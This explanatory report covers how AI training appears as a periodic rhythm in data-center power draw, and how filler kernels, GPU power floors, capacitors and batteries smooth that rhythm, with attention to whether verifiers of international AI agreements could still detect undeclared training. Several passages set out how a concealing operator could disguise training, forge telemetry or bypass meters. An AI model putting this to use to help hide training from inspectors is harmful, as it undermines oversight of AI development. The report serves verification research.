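# Power Smoothing, Shared Clusters and the Detection of AI Training

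## What does AI training look like on a power meter, and why would an inspector look there?

AI developers train large models in data centers that hold tens of thousands of accelerators, the chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that do most of the arithmetic. A large training run can last for months. The developer then runs the finished model to answer users' requests, which is called serving, or inference. Training and inference use the same kind of chip, often in the same building, but they draw power differently. In the usual form of training, all the chips compute together and then pause together, so the whole building's power draw rises and falls roughly once a second.

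Electric utilities dislike such a load, and data center operators have spent several years learning to flatten it, a practice called power smoothing. Researchers who study how governments could enforce a future agreement on AI see the rhythm as possible evidence. A verifier (an outside party that checks what a data center runs) might use it to detect undeclared training.

### One step of training

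Training proceeds in steps, each of which uses a small batch of the training data. Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, describe the sequence in *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*. Each accelerator chip receives its own share of the batch. In the forward pass, it runs that data through the model to produce predictions. In the backward pass, it computes gradients, which give the direction and amount by which each parameter should change to reduce the error. The chips have processed different data, so their gradients differ. They exchange them over the network in an operation called an all-reduce, which sums or averages the gradients and gives every chip the same result. The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into new parameter values, then updates every copy of the model identically, and the next step starts.

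In synchronous training, no chip can start the next step until every chip has finished its share of the current one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 models, reports that a single slow component can hold up thousands of GPUs.

During the forward and backward passes, an accelerator draws close to its thermal design power (TDP), its rated sustained power. While accelerators exchange gradients, their arithmetic units do little work and the power draw can fall almost to the idle level. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for server racks, reports an 80% drop within milliseconds for NVIDIA's H100 chip. A job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts (MW) while computing and 7 MW while communicating, or 700 watts per chip and 140 watts per chip respectively. Programmers overlap communication with computation where possible, but most jobs of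 this type still pause significantly at the end of each step, according to Choukse and colleagues.

The size of the swing depends on timing as much as on the number of chips. If *N* chips each swing by an amount *d* in step, the total swings by *N* × *d*. If each chip moved independently, most of the changes would cancel, and the typical fluctuation would grow only with √*N* × *d*. With the figures above, *d* is 560 watts, so 50,000 chips in step swing by 28 MW, while the same chips moving independently would typically fluctuate by about 0.13 MW.

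The iteration cadence is the rate at which training steps repeat. A step that takes *T* seconds gives a cadence of 1/*T*, and a chart of the power signal by frequency has a narrow peak at that rate, usually near one cycle per second. At longer intervals, the job interrupts this cycle to save a copy of the model to storage (a checkpoint), and the accelerators idle while it does. Power draw also jumps when a run starts and drops sharply when it ends or crashes.

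### Why serving has no common beat

The load of a serving system rises and falls with user demand. Each request has a short first phase, prefill, in which the model processes the prompt, and a longer second phase, decode, in which it generates the answer piece by piece. Decode draws less power because it spends much of its time waiting for memory, while prefill is heavy on arithmetic. *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) puts GPUs at maximum power during prefill and often below half of that during decode.

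A decoding chip repeats a step for every piece of text, but a regular beat is hard to find because modern serving software adds and removes requests at every step (continuous batching), which keeps changing the work per step. Prompts also arrive at random, and nothing synchronises separate copies of a model. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated serving under these assumptions in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. Serving fluctuated even more than training in the relevant frequency band, but the fluctuations were spread across the band, and the contrast between peak and background was about ten times lower. They chose a deliberately large size for the serving fluctuations to make detection hard, so the result supports the general argument more than any particular number.

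Industry accounts agree that training draws power in a different pattern from other data center work. In NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, a heat map of conventional data center work looks random from chip to chip, while in training every GPU enters the same power state at once. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that inference "does not create similar electrical patterns". That is probably slightly overstated. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues point out that serving a large reasoning model to millions of people can tie many servers together, and that such a system begins to resemble training, though they expect its power swings to be milder.

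### From the grid to the chip

Where the power draw is measured matters a great deal, because electricity passes through several stages before it reaches an accelerator. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes these stages at a Meta site with 83,000 NVIDIA GB200 GPUs. Grid power reaches main switchboards, then smaller switchboards, then panels that feed the racks.

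| Metering point | Capacity at Meta's site | What a meter there would take in |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site | 150 MW | Five buildings, with chips, network, storage and cooling |
| Building | About 30 MW | Four data halls |
| Main switchboard | About 3 MW | A third of a data hall, with some of its cooling |
| Power panel | Up to 197.5 kW | Several racks |
| Rack | About 43 kW for the GPUs alone, at their highest setting | 36 GPUs and their host processors |
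| Accelerator | Up to 1.2 kW | One chip |

The voltage falls in stages between the grid and the chip. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) maps the general sequence. A transformer lowers the utility's supply to about 480 volts, the rack's power supply converts that to about 48 volts of direct current, a converter on the server board lowers it to about 12 volts, and a regulator next to the chip delivers roughly 1 volt. Newer designs carry 800 volts of direct current much closer to the chips. Energy can be stored at two points, in the building's uninterruptible power supply and in batteries inside the racks. Storage separates the two sides electrically, so meters upstream and downstream of it can record quite different traces of the same work.

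A meter on the whole site is cheap and easy to guard, but it combines the power used for training with that of everything else in the buildings. Metering each chip gives the clearest signal, but a verifier would need thousands of meters and might have to change the servers. Kimpson and colleagues expect a real agreement would mostly allow meters at the rack or the facility's input, taking about ten readings a second. Existing instruments are not always accurate enough. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently overstated consumption, though nobody was trying to deceive anyone. Meta corrects these readings using sensors at the panels.

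### Three cues

An inspector could use a record of power or chip activity to determine the rhythm of the power draw, its average level, and the pattern of utilization over hours and days.

Of these, the rhythm is the most specific to training. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a detector that follows this rhythm caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of permitted work. The detector picks up a periodic schedule, so other machinery with a similar cycle would set it off too.

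A site's average power draw shows how much energy it uses but very little about what the energy is for. The job that swings between 35 and 7 MW would average 26.6 MW if it computed for 70% of each step, and a serving cluster can easily draw the same. For smaller sites, *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, reports that 10,000 H100-class chips draw about 10 MW continuously, which a utility can observe but which blends in with other facilities of that size. Below about 1 MW, there is hardly anything to single a site out. Average power is more useful when the operator has declared its work, because the verifier can then check whether the declared jobs account for all the energy. Even then, energy use gives only a rough estimate of computation, because a chip's utilization can be anywhere from under 1% to around 90%.

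Utilization over hours and days can help distinguish training from serving users. People send fewer requests at night, while a training run keeps its chips busy around the clock for weeks, with breaks for checkpoints and failures. Accelerators record their own utilization, and a power meter gives a rougher version of the same curve. A flat curve is suggestive evidence of training at best, because a company that fills its quiet hours with bulk jobs for customers would also have one without doing any training.

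### Why a rule on training needs outside evidence

Suppose two governments agree to forbid training runs above a certain size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats verification as a problem of showing that known chips are not taking part in such a run. This is hard to show at the level of the chip because training and other AI work use the same basic arithmetic. Inspectors could read the code, but code and model weights may be among a government's most closely guarded secrets. They could also re-run samples of the declared work, but that requires a data center both sides trust. Power draw and utilization are attractive by comparison because they reveal so little.

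Scher and Thiergart doubted that these signals would be enough on their own. They thought a state could disguise training as serving by accepting, for example, a 20% slowdown, which it could easily tolerate. They suggested giving an inspector temporary access to the code while the operator runs permitted work, recording the power signature of that work, and later flagging whatever departs from it. The inspector would then compare the signal with a known signature instead of judging whether it looks like training in general, and an operator hiding training would have to imitate that signature. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since tried this on a single GPU, with good results so long as the baseline was recorded completely and honestly.

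Power meters are only one part of the most detailed scheme so far. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, propose six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- taps on the network between chips
- analog sensors, such as power meters
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
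- national intelligence work

They separate checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work. The analog sensors mainly help rule out undeclared work at data centers the verifier already knows about, since a meter there cannot reveal a secret data center elsewhere.

Accelerators already report their power, temperature, memory use and utilization (on-chip telemetry), and built-in features could in principle log exactly what code ran. An inspector could use this data, but the operator controls the machine that produces it, and a concealing operator, one that trains while declaring something else, has a motive to forge it. Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips would hold up against a state. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in comparable features of its own and AMD's products, and makers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after the chip leaves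 the factory. If flawed chips had to be replaced, four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A separate meter avoids much of this. A verifier can clamp it around a supply cable in an existing building, seal it and inspect the seal. This still requires some cooperation, because an operator could bypass the meter with a hidden cable or an unmetered generator. Baker and colleagues would have inspectors look for both. The operator's main fear is that the device might contain spying equipment, so the two sides would have to vet the design together.

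### How the swings became a public problem

The Uptime Institute reported in July 2026 that the data center industry first noticed these power swings in 2023, when the first large training clusters came online. A year later, a short passage in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* brought them to a wider audience. Meta's engineers wrote that tens of thousands of GPUs may raise or lower their power consumption at the same moment, when they wait for a checkpoint or an exchange of data, or when a whole job starts or stops. The resulting fluctuations were on the order of tens of megawatts, "stretching the limits of the power grid". Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues noted that this was a cluster of only 24,000 GPUs and 30 MW, and that the problem had surprised the leading laboratories.

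Sites have since grown toward a gigawatt. Choukse and colleagues describe power swings of tens or hundreds of megawatts, at frequencies that can coincide with the natural oscillations of long transmission lines and turbine shafts. They cite a January 2019 incident, unrelated to AI, in which a disturbance of about 200 MW from one unstable generating unit in Florida set off oscillations that stopped only when the unit went out of service. The swings also damage equipment inside data centers. In Fortune's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (2026), Drew Baglino, whose company develops hardware to manage the fluctuations, put the momentary peak of a one-gigawatt facility at 1.5 gigawatts.

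Operators therefore have good reason to smooth their power draw, and utilities have good reason to press them to do so. *EasyRider* proposes a design in which a rack's draw can fall by 80% almost at once while the load on the grid changes over tens of seconds. This solves the grid's problem, but training steps that come about once per second are far too fast for their power swings to pass through the smoothing intact. A verifier whose only meter is on the grid side may therefore see much the same smooth line whether the chips are training or serving. The smoothing equipment would not be suspicious either, since an honest operator would install it too.

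## How do chips fill the gaps in a training run's power draw?

An accelerator's power draw falls during training when its arithmetic units run out of work, and the most direct way to keep it up is to give them more. Software can do this by running a filler kernel, a small GPU program that does useless arithmetic while training waits. NVIDIA has also built controls into its recent chips that limit how fast the power draw can change and how far it can fall.

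Filler work is harder for an inspector to get around than a battery because it changes the power the chips themselves draw. A battery leaves that draw unchanged, so an inspector can still measure it by placing a meter between the battery and the chips. With filler work, no power meter upstream of the chips can recover the original pattern.

Choukse and colleagues recorded the power draw of a large training job on racks of H100 chips and split the record by frequency. The energy of the fluctuations was concentrated between 0.2 and 3 hertz (cycles per second), which corresponds to cycles lasting from a third of a second to five seconds. An inspector would search this band for the iteration cadence, and utilities most want operators to remove fluctuations in the same band.

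### Starting filler work when activity drops

The same engineers built a software system called Firefly. An obvious design would start the filler kernel whenever the training program begins to exchange gradients. They rejected it because power falls when the computing kernels finish, and the start of communication is not a reliable sign of that moment. Firefly relies on the chip's own measurements instead:

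1. The server's main processor reads the GPU's activity counters about once a millisecond.
2. When activity falls below a preset level, Firefly starts a series of matrix multiplications, scaled to raise the power draw by the required amount.
3. From time to time the filler kernel pauses, and Firefly reads the counters again. The counters cover the whole chip and do not separate one program from another, so Firefly has to stop its own work to find out whether training has resumed.
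4. If training has resumed, the filler stays off until activity next falls.

Firefly could raise a chip's power draw to 100% of TDP, and it slowed training by less than 5%. The slowdown occurs partly because the filler takes up memory and computing capacity, and partly because it keeps running for a moment after training resumes from a pause.

The main difficulty is starting the filler work quickly enough. NVIDIA's data center chips can report power and activity with a delay of 1 to 100 milliseconds, but the dependable readings are the slow ones. The filler has to start every 50 milliseconds to counter a swing that repeats 20 times a second, so readings with a 100-millisecond delay arrive too late. Firefly therefore uses the fast readings, and processing them takes up many processor cores and some of the bandwidth between the processor and the GPU.

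Choukse and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. Firefly and the training job share each GPU through an NVIDIA feature called Multi-Process Service, so a fault in the filler can crash the training job. Most large cloud providers give customers direct control of their GPUs, so a provider needs the customer's help to install anything like Firefly. The filler also wastes energy. A useful low-priority job could replace the filler, but saving and restoring that job's state at every gap would delay the smoothing and slow the training.

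They add that an operator may have to retune the filler when the training job changes, to make sure "the primary power patterns are well hidden" from the grid. This also matters for inspection, because a filler tuned for one job may leave part of another job's power pattern visible.

### Running filler work all the time

Meta's engineers also considered using a trigger to start filler work, but rejected the idea. Ardestani and colleagues explain that a trigger inside the training program would have required substantial changes to PyTorch, the software framework Meta uses for training, and that Meta's power monitoring was too slow for a trigger based on power readings to work in time. Their filler kernel instead runs continuously beside the training job.

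It runs on the Tensor Cores, the circuits in an NVIDIA chip that multiply matrices. All its data stays in registers, the small stores next to the arithmetic units, so it does not compete with training for the chip's main memory or cache. Running alone, it raises a GB200 chip's power draw to nearly 800 watts.

A program like this would normally slow training badly, because it needs the same circuits as the training job. Meta avoids most of the conflict by having the filler time its own instructions. A GPU consists of many small processors. When the filler's instructions on one of them take longer than a preset threshold, the training job is probably using that processor, so the filler leaves it alone. Because the filler detects training activity from these delays, the system needs no activity counters or constant polling by the server's main processor. Ardestani and colleagues measured a performance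 loss of less than 3%. An engineer can turn on the whole system with a single setting.

The two performance figures come from different chips and different jobs, so they do not show that Meta's design is more efficient. Both are at most a quarter of the 20% slowdown that Scher and Thiergart thought a state could tolerate. However, filler kernels only flatten the power draw, which is easier than making training resemble serving. The figures also leave out the extra electricity that the kernels use.

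### Controls built into the chip

NVIDIA introduced power smoothing in hardware with the GB200. Its tuning guide for that system, *Power and Thermals*, explains that the feature is meant to prevent failures at the utility, at transformers and in uninterruptible power supplies, which are caused by power swings when synchronized jobs start and stop together. The guide's examples are batch processing and scientific computing, so an inspector can't treat the feature being switched on as evidence of AI training.

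Choukse and colleagues describe the main settings:

- The *ramp-up* and *ramp-down rates* limit how fast the chip's draw may rise or fall, in watts per second.
- The *power floor* is the lowest draw allowed while a job is running, as a share of TDP.
- The *stop delay* is how long the chip stays at the floor without any real work before its draw begins to fall.

At the start of a job, the draw climbs to the floor at the permitted rate. It can then move between the floor and the ceiling as fast as the work requires. When the work pauses, the chip burns enough power to stay at the floor. If no new work arrives before the stop delay runs out, the draw declines at the permitted rate. A long delay wastes energy, but if the delay is short, the chip may already be ramping down when work resumes, and the slow climb back delays the job. The chip's own power controller does all this, so it can respond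 much faster than a program that has to read counters first.

Choukse and colleagues set the floor to 65% of TDP on real GB200 chips and ran an artificial program that switches between high and low load. The recorded power followed the intended sequence of ramp-up, steady phase, stop delay and ramp-down. This shows that the mechanism works, but training has a less regular load than the test program. For a more realistic case, they simulated a 90% floor on the power trace from the H100 job and found that energy use rose by 10.5%.

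That percentage would differ for another job, since it depends on how long and how deep the gaps are. Suppose that a job draws *P* while computing, for a share *c* of each step, and *g* during the rest. A floor at *F* then raises its energy use by

(1 − *c*)(*F* − *g*) / (*cP* + (1 − *c*)*g*).

For the job that swings between 35 and 7 MW and computes for 70% of each step, a 90% floor is 31.5 MW, and the formula gives an increase of about 28%. The gaps in the H100 trace must have been shorter or shallower than those in this simple example.

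Power smoothing also wears out the circuitry that performs it, according to the manual for NVIDIA's command-line tool. The tool reports the percentage of the circuitry's lifetime that remains. The rate of wear depends on how often the feature operates and how much extra energy it burns. Choukse and colleagues considered the expected lifetime reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years of service, but they wanted to see the feature used in real training before relying on that estimate. An inspector could also use this figure as a rough record of how much gap-filling a chip has done, provided the operator has not tampered with the report.

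### Starts, stops and crashes

The GB300 system, a later version of the GB200, has separate controls for the jump in power at the start of a run and the drop at its end. According to NVIDIA, the power controller first caps every GPU's power, then raises the cap slowly enough for the grid to follow.

The end of a job is harder to handle because it may come without warning. NVIDIA's driver software tracks a running average of each GPU's power. When the average shows that the chip has gone idle, the driver switches on a circuit that burns power at a constant rate. If the job resumes, the circuit switches off at once. Otherwise, it lowers the draw gradually and then disengages. A crash that would have appeared on a meter as a sudden drop instead appears as a level stretch followed by a gradual decline. A pause to save a checkpoint may hardly appear at all if it ends before the decline begins.

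The operator can adjust this behavior through settings that, according to NVIDIA, include separate power floors for active and idle GPUs, how long a GPU idles before its power draw declines, and how fast the draw declines. The GB300 relies on capacitors in the rack's power shelves to smooth the fast swings inside each training step.

### Which chips have these features?

According to NVIDIA's *Power Smoothing Information*, a reference page for programmers, the controls exist on Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, and on newer ones. Only someone with administrator rights can enable them, choose a profile or change a setting. So an inspector who knows only which chips a building contains cannot tell whether smoothing is on or how high the floor is.

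Choukse and colleagues note that developers can program the settings from within the server, and a cloud provider can program them from outside it. A provider could therefore smooth a customer's training run without the customer's involvement, which Firefly does not allow.

According to the *Change Log* for NVIDIA's management software, driver version 570 introduced basic power smoothing. Version 590 added a variant called Delayed Power Smoothing, along with changes for Rubin, the chip generation after Blackwell. Version 610 added a status reading for State-Of-Charge Power Smoothing, whose name suggests a link to energy storage. Choukse and colleagues had recommended such a link. With a reading of how full the rack's storage is, the chips can burn power when the storage can no longer absorb a swing.

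According to the NVIDIA manual, Delayed Power Smoothing uses two power floors, one of which applies while the GPU is actively working. The controller tracks the chip's average power and switches to the other floor when that average falls too low. It can set this second floor from the chip's recent average instead of a fixed percentage. An operator could presumably keep the working floor low, so that the chip wastes little energy during the brief gap in each step, and use the second floor for real interruptions. The chip's power draw would then still dip once a second, and the capacitors would have to absorb the dips. If operators come to prefer this setup, a meter on the chip side of the capacitors will be more useful to a verifier than it would be with a fixed 90% floor.

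Filler kernels need no special circuitry, so an operator can run them on older NVIDIA chips such as the H100 and, in principle, on any programmable accelerator from another manufacturer, though Firefly itself depends on NVIDIA software. If a chip's data sheet lists no power floor, that is therefore only weak evidence that the chip's power draw reflects its real workload.

### What is left of the rhythm?

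A power floor does not remove the rhythm, because the draw can still vary above it. On the GB200, the floor can be set no higher than 90% of TDP. The chip can also exceed its TDP for up to about 50 milliseconds, typically when computation resumes, and operators can cap these peaks no lower than 110% of TDP. Even at the tightest settings, the draw can therefore vary by 20% of TDP. Choukse and colleagues give the example of a 100 MW job under a utility limit of 10 MW on rapid fluctuations. The chip's own controls cannot meet that limit, so the researchers suggest combining them with a system like Firefly.

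If the chips in the 35 MW job had a 90% floor, the swing would shrink from 28 MW to 3.5 MW, ignoring the brief peaks. The rhythm an inspector looks for would keep the same frequency but have one-eighth of its former height. Detectors often work with signal power, which varies with the square of the height and would fall to 1/64 of its former value.

Even so, 3.5 MW is far more than the about 0.13 MW by which the same chips' total draw would fluctuate if each varied independently, because the floor shrinks each chip's swing but leaves the chips synchronized. On a building's meter, the remaining rhythm would still have to be distinguishable from the building's other power use. Only a meter close to the chips would be likely to detect the peaks above TDP, since a rack's power supplies normally keep them from reaching the rest of the building.

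Filler kernels have no such limit in principle, because they can raise the draw to the full TDP. The fluctuations that remain depend on the short delay before the filler starts, the overlap when training resumes, and the pauses in which Firefly checks its counters. Choukse and colleagues do not report a frequency spectrum of the power draw with Firefly running, so the size of these fluctuations is unknown. They also propose a fast monitoring system that watches the data center's power for dangerous frequencies and slows or disconnects equipment if they appear, which suggests they do not expect smoothing to be perfect. An inspector looking for the iteration cadence would use much the same measurement.

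Meta's result sounds far more complete. Ardestani and colleagues show a power record from a "region-scale training cluster" and write that "training related pulses are completely mitigated" with the smoother on. They don't say how many of the site's 83,000 GPUs ran the smoother for this test.

The claim of complete removal is hard to reconcile with the power figures in the same paper. Meta ended up limiting these GPUs to 1,020 watts each, and the filler reaches about 800 watts. If each chip drew 1,020 watts while computing and 800 while waiting, its power would still swing by 220 watts, and 83,000 chips in step would swing by about 18 MW. The real swing may well be smaller, because chips do not always compute at their limit and communication draws some power on top of the filler. The meter may also have been too slow to show the remaining swing.

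Ardestani and colleagues do not name the meter behind this record or give its sampling rate. They do describe Meta's routine instruments. The power supply in each rack averages its readings over one second, and Meta's system logs the result every few seconds. The system that polls larger electrical equipment takes a reading every three seconds at best. Averaging over one second reduces a regular swing at *f* cycles per second to a share |sin(π*f*) / (π*f*)| of its true size:

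| Length of one cycle | Frequency | Share of the swing left after one-second averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.2 Hz | 94% |
| 2 seconds | 0.5 Hz | 64% |
| 1.25 seconds | 0.8 Hz | 23% |
| 1 second | 1 Hz | 0% |
| 0.67 seconds | 1.5 Hz | 21% |
| 0.33 seconds | 3 Hz | 0% |

The power swings of a training job with steps of exactly one second would vanish from such a record even without smoothing. Infrequent logging can also distort the record. With one reading every three seconds, a chart can correctly show only cycles longer than six seconds, and any faster cycle that survives the averaging appears as a false, slower one.

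The claim that the smoother removed the pulses implies that the meter could detect pulses without it. If Meta used its routine instruments, the pulses may have been long pauses, such as checkpoints, or a distorted record of the training steps. The result would then show that the smoother removes slow swings across a whole site, which is valuable to a utility, but the once-a-second rhythm would remain largely untested. If Meta used a fast instrument, the result would be very bad for inspectors, because it would suggest that the smoother hides that rhythm too. Meta's stated aim, however, was only to reduce the swings to a safe level with little loss of performance, and swings that are safe for the grid could still be detectable.

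The evidence from Choukse and colleagues has the opposite gap. Their H100 trace is detailed enough to show the important frequencies, but they only simulated the 90% floor on that trace. Their hardware test used an artificial load. Neither team reports a high-frequency power record of a real training job with its power smoother turned on.

Such a record would not be difficult to make. A meter needs more than six readings a second to resolve a 3 Hz cycle, and Kimpson and colleagues expect an agreement to allow ten. Meta has already connected an oscilloscope to a rack to check the accuracy of its power supplies. If engineers left the same instrument running while they switched the smoother on and off, it would show how much of the rhythm remains at that rack. A test of the whole building would also have to account for differences in timing between racks, which Ardestani and colleagues put at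 milliseconds. Differences that small would blur the sharp edges of each swing but leave a one-second cycle almost unchanged.

Even a perfectly flat power record would not look like ordinary serving, which fluctuates with users' requests. If an operator declares that a building serves users, a steady draw close to the chips' maximum needs an explanation. An innocent operator may be working through a large backlog of bulk requests, or may have left an always-on filler running on every chip. A filler that reacts only to competition for the circuits will raise the power draw between user requests just as it does between training steps.

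## How do capacitors and batteries hide the swings from the grid?

A capacitor or battery between the chips and the grid charges while the chips wait and discharges while they compute, so the power drawn from the grid stays near the average. NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* compares such a buffer to a low-pass filter, a device that lets slow changes through and blocks fast ones.

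### How much storage does a 100 MW site need?

Suppose a site draws 100 MW while its chips compute, but once a second they pause for 0.3 seconds and the draw falls to 70 MW. Filling the whole dip would take 30 MW × 0.3 s = 9 megajoules (MJ), or 2.5 kilowatt-hours (kWh), about what an electric oven uses in an hour. The storage actually needs to handle less, because it can only return energy it has absorbed, so the draw from the grid settles at the average of 91 MW. The storage absorbs 21 MW during each pause and returns 9 MW during the computation, so 6.3 MJ passes through it every second.

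Little of that energy is lost. *Grid-Mode-Aware AI Data Center Power Smoothing via Bayesian-Optimized Hybrid Energy Storage System* (Mohammadi, Hoang et al., 2026) assumes that a battery loses 3% of the energy when charging and 3% when discharging. At that rate, the site would lose about 0.4 MW, or 0.4% of its average draw. Using filler kernels instead to hold the draw at 100 MW would add 9 MW, or 10%.

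Starts and stops require far more storage than pauses. If the run crashes and the utility wants the site's draw to fall in a straight line from 100 MW to zero over ten minutes, the storage has to absorb the power the chips no longer use. That is ½ × 100 MW × 600 s = 30 gigajoules, or 8.3 megawatt-hours (MWh), more than 3,000 times the energy of one pause.

So smoothing the training rhythm takes little stored energy but a lot of power, since the storage must switch between absorbing and supplying many megawatts twice a second. In a ramp, power jumps sharply at first and then changes slowly, and the difficulty is having enough capacity to store the energy. Choukse and colleagues thought starts and stops were too rare to justify filling racks with storage for them. They proposed having the chips burn power during ramps and using storage to smooth the rhythm.

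*Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang et al., 2026), a review of storage technologies, sorts the options by time scale. Capacitors at the chip act within milliseconds, storage in the rack covers milliseconds to seconds, the building's backup power system covers seconds to minutes, and large site batteries cover minutes to hours. Suppliers now sell site batteries for use on much shorter time scales.

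### Capacitors in the power shelf

In NVIDIA's GB300 racks, capacitors take up about half the volume of each power supply and store 65 joules per GPU. NVIDIA tested these power supplies in a GB200 rack that was training a language model, and found that the rack's peak demand on the grid fell by 30%. The old power supplies had passed the rack's fluctuations to the grid almost unchanged.

If a chip's draw falls from 1,200 to 240 watts, the capacitors' 65 joules per chip can absorb the difference for about 0.07 seconds. *EasyRider* gives a similar limit of about 60 milliseconds. Fully flattening a one-second training step that includes a 0.3-second pause at 240 watts would take about 200 joules per chip, three times what the shelf holds. NVIDIA's result therefore probably reflects brief dips and peaks, and a job with long, deep pauses would still produce regular power swings upstream of the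 shelf.

If the operator also sets a power floor of 90% on the chips, the same pause needs only about 25 joules per chip, which the capacitors can supply. Both features come with the same rack, and together they could remove a rhythm that neither would remove alone.

NVIDIA lists the capacitors as a feature of its Vera Rubin racks in a June 2026 data sheet. Santiago Grijalva, an electrical engineer at Georgia Tech, told Utility Dive that the technology was "a moderate big deal" but limited to NVIDIA's high-end systems.

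### A battery for each rack

A rack battery can cover the longer pauses. *EasyRider* (April 2026), a paper from a Stanford team, describes a power supply that sits between a rack and the rest of the building and smooths the rack's power draw in two stages. The first is a passive filter of capacitors and coils, which needs no control and removes fluctuations shorter than about 50 milliseconds. In the team's prototype, the filter takes effect above roughly 4 Hz, so a once-a-second rhythm passes through it.

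The second stage is a battery. Sensors detect a change in the rack's current, and a control circuit makes the battery absorb or supply the difference. The team didn't use software for this because a rack's monitoring system can take up to a second to detect a change. Software only corrects the battery's charge, which would otherwise drift over hours.

If *R* is the rack's draw and *G* the draw on the grid side, the battery loop enforces

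d*G*/d*t* = β(*R* − *G*).

The prototype uses β = 0.1 per second, so the grid-side draw moves toward the rack power at a rate of one tenth of the remaining gap per second. After a sudden fall in rack power, it closes 63% of the gap in 10 seconds and 95% in 30 seconds. The grid-side draw showed this shape in a prototype test where rack power fell by 80%.

When power falls, the battery has to absorb energy equal to the size of the fall divided by β. For an 80% fall at the prototype's 10 kW, that is 80 kilojoules, or 22 watt-hours. A battery of this type needs a capacity of at least 4.2 kWh to deliver 10 kW safely, so even a crash uses only about half a percent of it. The team likewise reports using less than 1% of the battery's capacity. It had to choose the battery for its power, which gave it far more capacity than smoothing requires.

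Some of the rhythm remains. If a job repeats every *T* seconds, computes for a share *c* of that time and swings by *D*, the same equation gives a remaining ripple of about β*Dc*(1 − *c*)*T*, as long as the steps are short. For the 50,000-GPU job, which swings by 28 MW and computes for 70% of each one-second step, the ripple is about 0.6 MW, or one-fiftieth of the swing. The filter shrinks the chips' random fluctuations at that frequency by the same factor, so the ripple stands out from them as clearly as before. It is more likely to be hidden by fluctuations from equipment outside the filter, such as cooling, or by meter errors.

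The Stanford team designed the prototype to meet limits on how fast the draw may change and on fluctuations above 2 Hz. This ripple repeats once a second, which is below 2 Hz, so the team was not trying to remove it. The evidence also comes from a 10 kW unit, while modern AI racks draw more than 100 kW. The team tested the unit with a scaled-down copy of the H100 power record from Choukse and colleagues and with power data from a two-GPU server training a small model. The parts cost about $3,500. At the same price per watt, the equipment for a GB200 rack would add less than 1.25% to the rack's cost.

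### Batteries at the grid connection

A site battery usually sits beside the data center and connects to the same supply, so its controls have to offset a load that does not pass through it. Tesla's *Battery Storage Applications at Data Centers* (2025), a presentation to a working group of the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes two ways to do this. In the simpler one, the system measures the load and charges or discharges the battery to compensate. This works for slow variations, but the delay in the controls makes it too slow for fast ones.

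The other way is grid-forming control, in which the battery's inverter (the device that turns its direct current into alternating current) helps hold the voltage steady. When the load changes suddenly, the battery and the grid each take a share of the change, depending on how easily current flows along each path. The battery responds without waiting for a command, but some of the swing always reaches the grid. Tesla combines the two methods and says this removes at least 70% of the fast variations.

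In *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing*, Lyu, Du and colleagues (2026) cite another manufacturer's lower estimate that its grid-forming batteries offset 40% to 60% of the fluctuations. At the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, they simulated a 300 MW battery beside a data center whose draw varied by as much as 375 MW. The battery cancelled the swings when load measurements were instant, but the smoothing failed when they arrived 9 to 11 milliseconds late.

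A delay of 10 milliseconds matters, though it is tiny compared with a training step, because this controller copies the waveform of the alternating current, which completes a cycle every 16.7 milliseconds on a 60 Hz grid. The delay shifts the copy by 216 degrees, more than half a cycle, so the battery injects current at the wrong moments. Lyu and colleagues added a predictor that estimates the present current from the late measurement. The largest swing then fell from 375 to 47 MW, and fluctuations between 0.1 and 5 Hz fell by 95%. Fluctuations above 10 Hz grew, though they made up a small part of the total. For another job, whose power fluctuated mainly near 5 Hz, the largest swing fell by only 69%.

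Other engineers combine two kinds of storage. A battery holds plenty of energy but wears out under constant fast cycling. A supercapacitor, which stores much more than an ordinary capacitor, responds quickly but soon fills up. In *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations*, You, Lou and Yang (2026) send the slow part of the swing to the battery and the fast part to the supercapacitor. They point out that a fixed rule for this split can leave noticeable fluctuations when the workload changes, so they trained a controller that looks a short way ahead to reduce them. An inspector may therefore learn more from the moments when jobs start, stop or change than from the steady hours between them.

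The simulation by Mohammadi and colleagues combines a 40 MW battery with 20 MW of supercapacitors. While demand varied between 75 and 160 MW, the draw from the grid stayed mostly between 120 and 130 MW. A 20 MW oscillation at 0.5 Hz shrank to less than 1 MW. An oscillation of that size and frequency moves only about 3.5 kWh in and out of the supercapacitors, which had 240 kWh of usable capacity, so power rather than energy capacity was again the constraint. The result may not hold at other frequencies, because the team tuned the controller to suppress 0.5 Hz, where its model of the grid was most vulnerable. The simulation also computed only four points a second, too few to represent oscillations faster than 2 Hz.

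| Storage | Basis of the figure | Share of the swing left on the grid side |
|---|---|---|
| Rack battery, as in *EasyRider* | Calculation above, one-second steps | About 2% |
| Site battery with prediction | Simulation by Lyu and colleagues, 0.1 to 5 Hz | About 5% |
| Site battery with supercapacitors | Simulation by Mohammadi and colleagues, 0.5 Hz | Under 5% |
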